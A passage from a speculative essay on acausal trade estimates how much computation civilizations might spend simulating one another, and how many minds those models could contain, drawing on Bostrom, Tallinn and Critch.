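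A modeler can more easily get a mind's approval after creating it, but can also more easily engineer that approval. Bostrom and Shulman think that AIs able to judge their own creation ought to be likely to approve of it. But they warn that makers could engineer consent, or make vast numbers of copies of one unusually compliant individual. They would therefore try not to create minds whose lives would probably be miserable, even if those minds would be glad to exist. A modeler can apply this standard before anyone exists to consent, if it can predict, without first simulating them, how the lives in its model would go.

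## What share of its computation a civilization would spend, and how many minds that could mean

The number of minds that acausal trade could create depends on how much modeling is worth doing. A civilization should keep improving its models as long as the next unit of resources adds more to its expected gains from trade than it could achieve elsewhere. It shouldn't start modeling if the whole effort would use resources worth more than the gains from trade.

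When one civilization models another, most of the benefit goes to the one being modeled. If suffering reducers learn exactly which art distant civilizations love, those civilizations get better art, and the suffering reducers gain only if others study them just as carefully. An evidential reasoner can count on this to some extent, because its own decision to model carefully is evidence that similar civilizations do the same. It therefore makes sense to compare policies by what would happen if every civilization followed them.

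### A ceiling on modeling

Suppose that in the square-root example every civilization spends a share *m* of its resources on modeling, then makes the best deal with what remains. Output grows with the square root of resources, so everyone's expected utility shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *m*). Trade still beats having no deal and no models if

√(1 − *m*) × √((1 − *q*)² + *q*²) > 1 − *q*,

which holds when *m* is below *q*²/((1 − *q*)² + *q*²). This is also the share of resources that each side gives to the other's values in the best deal. It comes to 50% at *q* = 0.5, 10% at *q* = 0.25 and 1.2% at *q* = 0.1.

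These percentages illustrate one simple model and are not estimates of what real civilizations would spend. They also depend heavily on the shape of the returns. The same calculation with the logarithmic returns in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives much higher ceilings.

| Probability *q* of the other type | Square-root returns | Logarithmic returns, 100 units | Logarithmic returns, a billion units |
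|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 80% | over 99.99% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 45% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 13% | 83% |

A civilization with logarithmic returns and a billion units of computation could lose most of them without losing much by its own values, so even a model that uses a great deal of computation could be worth having. But the ceiling is only the point where trade stops being worthwhile. How much computation a civilization chooses to use depends on how quickly its models improve.

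### Why the share could be tiny

Suppose a civilization starts out knowing nothing useful about its partner's values, and each millionth of its resources spent on modeling halves the chance that its beliefs about those values are wrong. With square-root returns and *q* = 0.5, it should stop after about 19 halvings, having spent 0.0019% of its resources, well below the 50% ceiling. The table compares this with a case where each halving takes a thousandth of its resources.

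| Probability *q* of the other type | Ceiling | Best spending if a halving takes a millionth | Best spending if a halving takes a thousandth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.0019% | 0.94% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 0.0017% | 0.71% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.0014% | 0.40% |

From the top row to the bottom, the ceiling falls by a factor of about 40, but the best spending falls by only about a quarter in the case where accuracy takes less computation. Making accuracy take a thousand times more computation raises the best spending several hundredfold. The computation needed for accuracy therefore matters much more here than the size of the gains.

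A civilization may need to spend very little computation on modeling others if, as Critch argues in *acausal normalcy*, reasoning can take the place of simulation. One commenter on the post doubted that simulation is never worthwhile, and thought it quite likely that some civilizations run simulations for acausal trade. The marginal rule gives this view some support, because even a civilization that relies mostly on arguments could find it worthwhile to run a few simulations to check them.

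A civilization can also use one model to deal with any number of partners of the same type. Suppose a good model of every important type takes one large computer a thousand years to build. If a civilization owns a billion such computers and expects them to last a billion years, the model takes 10⁻¹⁵ of its total computation. A civilization twice as large would need the same model, so it would spend half as large a share on it.

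People have guessed at related figures. Matolcsi thought humans could easily raise one part in ten million of their resources for his proposed payments to AIs. *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism* guesses that detailed simulations of planets close to colonizing space, run for any purpose, make up one millionth of all the years of sentient life that computers ever run. One reader thought the fraction should be much smaller.

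### What could make it larger

The number of types could push spending up. Suppose there are very many equally common types, again with square-root returns, and that civilizations trade in groups of *k* types whose members divide their resources equally among the group's values. Modeling each type takes a share *s* of a civilization's resources. Everyone's expected utility is then proportional to

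√(*k*(1 − *sk*)),

which is largest when *sk* = 1/2. Each civilization therefore spends half of everything it has on modeling, whatever the price of a model. If modeling one type takes a millionth of its resources, it models 500,000 types. If the price falls, it models more types and still spends half.

This result requires an almost endless supply of equally good partners. If only a thousand types of partner exist and modeling each takes a millionth of a civilization's resources, the civilization would spend only a thousandth of its resources on modeling them all. In reality, it would also start with the types that are most common or easiest to satisfy, so modeling later ones would bring less benefit.

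Mutual modeling can multiply the computation too, since the ε-grounded program runs a chain of about 1/ε simulations for each prediction.

Competition might have a similar effect. A partner that can predict the worst terms a civilization would accept may be able to hold out for them, so each side has a reason to model the other more closely. If both do, neither gains an advantage and both use up resources. Commitment races have the opposite effect, because a civilization that studies its rivals for too long may lose the chance to commit first.

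### Tallinn's search for other superintelligences

In *Why Now?* (2012), Jaan Tallinn, an investor who helped launch Skype, described a search that could take an enormous amount of computation. He wanted to explain why he found himself alive just before the creation of superintelligence, which may be the most important event in the history of the universe.

Tallinn supposes that superintelligences want to find and talk to one another. Light seems very slow to a fast mind, and it can never reach the most distant parts of the multiverse. A superintelligence could instead simulate other superintelligences and talk to the simulations. If two of them did this accurately, he thinks, the result could be indistinguishable from real communication. He discusses communication rather than trade, but a trader could use the same simulations.

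The superintelligence doesn't know whom to simulate, so Tallinn suggests that it try many physically possible superintelligences and keep the most interesting ones. To avoid computing anything twice, it would simulate one history up to the creation of a superintelligence, go back one step, and continue in a slightly different way. Then it would go back two steps, and so on. The simulated histories form a tree with a shared trunk and an exponentially growing number of branches near the end.

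For example, suppose a history lasts 10,000 years and splits in two at the start of each of its last 20 years, which gives it about a million different endings. Simulating a million separate histories would take about 10 billion simulated years, but simulating the shared years only once reduces the total to 2.1 million. About half of those simulated years fall in the final year of the history. If simulations like these are common, Tallinn argues, nobody should be surprised to live shortly before a superintelligence appears.

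The explanation may have implausible consequences. In the example, fewer than 1% of the simulated years fall more than ten years before the end. If histories split every second, nearly everyone in the tree would live within seconds of the end. One commenter raised this objection and added that superintelligences would presumably be more interested in each other than in each other's ancestors. Another replied that the origins of superintelligences matter to anyone who wants to know which ones there are to meet.

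A civilization that only wants to trade would have less reason to search so densely. Two histories that split a year before the end will often produce superintelligences with nearly the same values, so simulating the second adds little information. The marginal rule therefore favors fewer branches that split earlier. Simulating the shared history once would still reduce the number of lives, because the people who lived before the first split would not be simulated again for each branch.

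*Our Reality*, a later post, similarly describes a superintelligence that wants paperclips and simulates worlds about to build a superintelligence of their own. The post treats our world's complexity as evidence that we are in such a simulation, since an accurate model would need it. It also cites the simplicity of physical laws, since an efficient simulation would use simple laws, but concedes that this weakens the point about complexity.

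### Simulation or vivarium

In 2026, a commenter on Critch's essay about Schelling goodness argued that our world is probably a simulation, for a reason much like Tallinn's. According to the commenter, other civilizations will reasonably believe that our laws of physics describe some part of the multiverse, which gives them a strong practical reason to find out what happens under those laws. The commenter saw no other reason as strong for running a world like ours.

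Critch thinks it more likely that we live in what he calls a vivarium. He defines a simulation as something that represents something else, and a vivarium as a home for life that needn't represent anything. He imagines using a laptop in 2040 to create a world of creatures with thirteen tentacles, which don't correspond to anything he believes exists. The creatures might wrongly assume that anyone running their world on a computer must be simulating a civilization like theirs.

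He favors vivaria because many more of them are possible. He also questions why the commenter looks only for reasons, since many things exist that no one chose for a purpose. Reproduction, for example, creates a great deal without planning.

Counting the possible kinds of vivarium and simulation doesn't settle which is more common. If there were a million kinds of vivarium for every kind of simulation, but civilizations ran each kind of simulation a billion times as often, simulations would outnumber vivaria by a thousand to one. The commenter's argument depends on civilizations simulating one another on a large scale, which they might not do if proofs and statistical models are good enough. Critch thinks that others can respond to what we do by proving things about us without simulating us, and that this probably has a stronger effect than simulation.

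The distinction also affects how many minds to attribute to acausal trade. A civilization that stopped trading would no longer need simulations of its partners, but it might keep all its vivaria.

### From computation to minds

*Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) gives rough figures for converting computation into minds. Bostrom cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second using only known design principles. He also cites a calculation that physics limits a one-kilogram computer to 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second, which is far beyond any known design.

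Bostrom gives two estimates of the computing power needed to simulate a human brain. Scaling up from a piece of the retina that engineers have replicated suggests about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Counting synapses and how often they fire suggests 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. A simulation might need more if the inner workings of each synapse matter, or less if the brain has many redundant parts to compensate for unreliable ones. Alien minds could also differ greatly from human ones.

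One billionth of such a computer performs 10³³ operations per second. If running one brain takes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, that is enough for between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ brains at once. About 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, so even the lower figure is 100,000 times that number.

Bostrom estimates that simulating all of human mental history would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. He multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year and the number of operations a brain performs per second. The product is actually about 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷, about 15 times what he reports. This hardly affects his conclusion, because a planet-sized computer could still perform the larger number in about 15 millionths of a second.

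Simulated brains also need a world to live in. Bostrom thinks a simulator can leave out most of it, such as the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior, as long as the inhabitants don't notice, and that the simulator could edit the memories of anyone who noticed a mistake. A modeler has a stricter standard because it wants to know how a civilization would really develop. Leaving out a detail that would have caused a plague or a war could change the answer. A simulation that started from chemistry would probably use almost all its computation on things other than brains, so it would contain far fewer minds for the same computation.

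A simulated world's computers may take more computation to simulate than anything else in it. If the inhabitants build a planet-sized computer and use it fully, simulating it takes at least 10⁴² operations for every simulated second, enough to simulate 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ brains. Bostrom suggests that simulating even one civilization this advanced might take too much computation, in which case simulators would stop shortly before their subjects reached that stage.

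### How many histories would be worth running

Simulated histories take so little of a mature civilization's resources that the marginal rule could permit a vast number of them. Suppose a civilization estimates how common art lovers are by simulating *n* independent histories and counting, and the true share is 25%. With square-root returns, the sampling error lowers everyone's expected utility by a fraction of about 0.24/*n*. Running the histories lowers it by about half the share of resources they take.

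Suppose the civilization has one planet-sized computer for a billion years, and each history it simulates contains as many people as have ever lived on Earth. At the highest estimate of the computation a brain requires, and assuming the environment requires none, one history takes about 5 × 10⁻²² of the civilization's resources. The best number of histories is then about 30 billion, or about a trillion at the lowest estimate. The civilization would therefore create 3 × 10²¹ to 10²³ people while using at most about 15 trillionths of its resources.

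A civilization with a million times the resources would run a thousand times as many histories, and these would take up a thousandth as large a share of its computation. So the number of minds can grow even as the share falls.

The example assumes that simulated histories are unbiased samples. If they overstate the share of art lovers by one percentage point, that bias does more harm than sampling error once the civilization has run about 1,900 histories. Running more would still be worth the tiny amount of computation it takes, but improving the simulations would be more useful.

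Concern for the inhabitants could greatly reduce the number, but only if the civilization gave their suffering a great deal of weight. Suppose it regards a miserable simulated year as being as bad as a good year is good. The computation for the miserable year could have supported a good year instead, so counting the misery only doubles what the civilization gives up for each history, and the best number of histories falls by about 30%. If a miserable year counts as a million times as bad as a good year is good, the best number falls by a factor of a thousand. At Bostrom's highest estimate for a brain, that leaves about 30 million histories and 3 × 10¹⁸ people. This calculation doesn't apply to a civilization that refuses to create miserable lives at all.

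### Which assumption matters most

The number of minds running at once is

computing power × share spent on modeling × fraction of modeling that runs minds ÷ operations per mind.

The fraction of modeling computation used to run minds is the hardest to estimate. It would be close to 1 if a civilization did all its modeling by running detailed human-like brains in a very simple environment, and 0 if it used only proofs and statistics. The figures in the table are again for a civilization that devotes one billionth of one planet-sized computer to modeling.

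| Fraction of modeling that runs minds | Minds at 10¹⁷ operations each | Minds at 10¹⁴ operations each |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
| One thousandth | 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ |
| One millionth | 10¹⁰ | 10¹³ |
| One trillionth | 10,000 | 10 million |
| None | 0 | 0 |

If only a millionth of the computation spent on modeling runs minds, that is still at least 10 billion minds, more than the number of people alive today. The number would fall below one only if the fraction were smaller than 10⁻¹⁶, or 10⁻¹⁹ at the lower estimate of the computation a brain needs.

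Simplifying the people in a simulation might not reduce the fraction much. Bostrom considers simulations that contain only a few complete people, surrounded by "shadow-people" with just enough detail to seem real. He doesn't know how much less computation these would take, or whether anything could behave exactly like a person without being conscious. If nothing could, a modeler that replaced people with convincing shadow-people would still be running minds.

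The other assumptions vary widely too. The table shows how much each would change the total if the rest stayed the same.

| Assumption | Range | Effect on the number of minds |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second for one mind | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | Up to 1,000 times |
| Share of computation spent on modeling | 10⁻¹⁵ to 1/2 | Up to 500 trillion times |
| Planet-sized computers | 1 to 10²² | Up to 10²² times |
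| Fraction of modeling that runs minds | 0 to 1 | From none to the maximum |

The estimate of how much computation a brain requires has the best evidence behind it but affects the number of minds least. The size of the civilization could affect that number enormously. A civilization with one planet-sized computer for each of 10²² stars could run 10³² to 10³⁵ minds at once by using only 10⁻¹⁵ of its computation for modeling.

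Of the four factors, only the fraction of modeling that runs minds can reduce the number of minds to zero without ending the modeling. A planet-sized computer that used 10⁻¹⁵ of its computation for modeling could run 10 billion to 10 trillion minds, but a far larger civilization that used only mindless models would run none.
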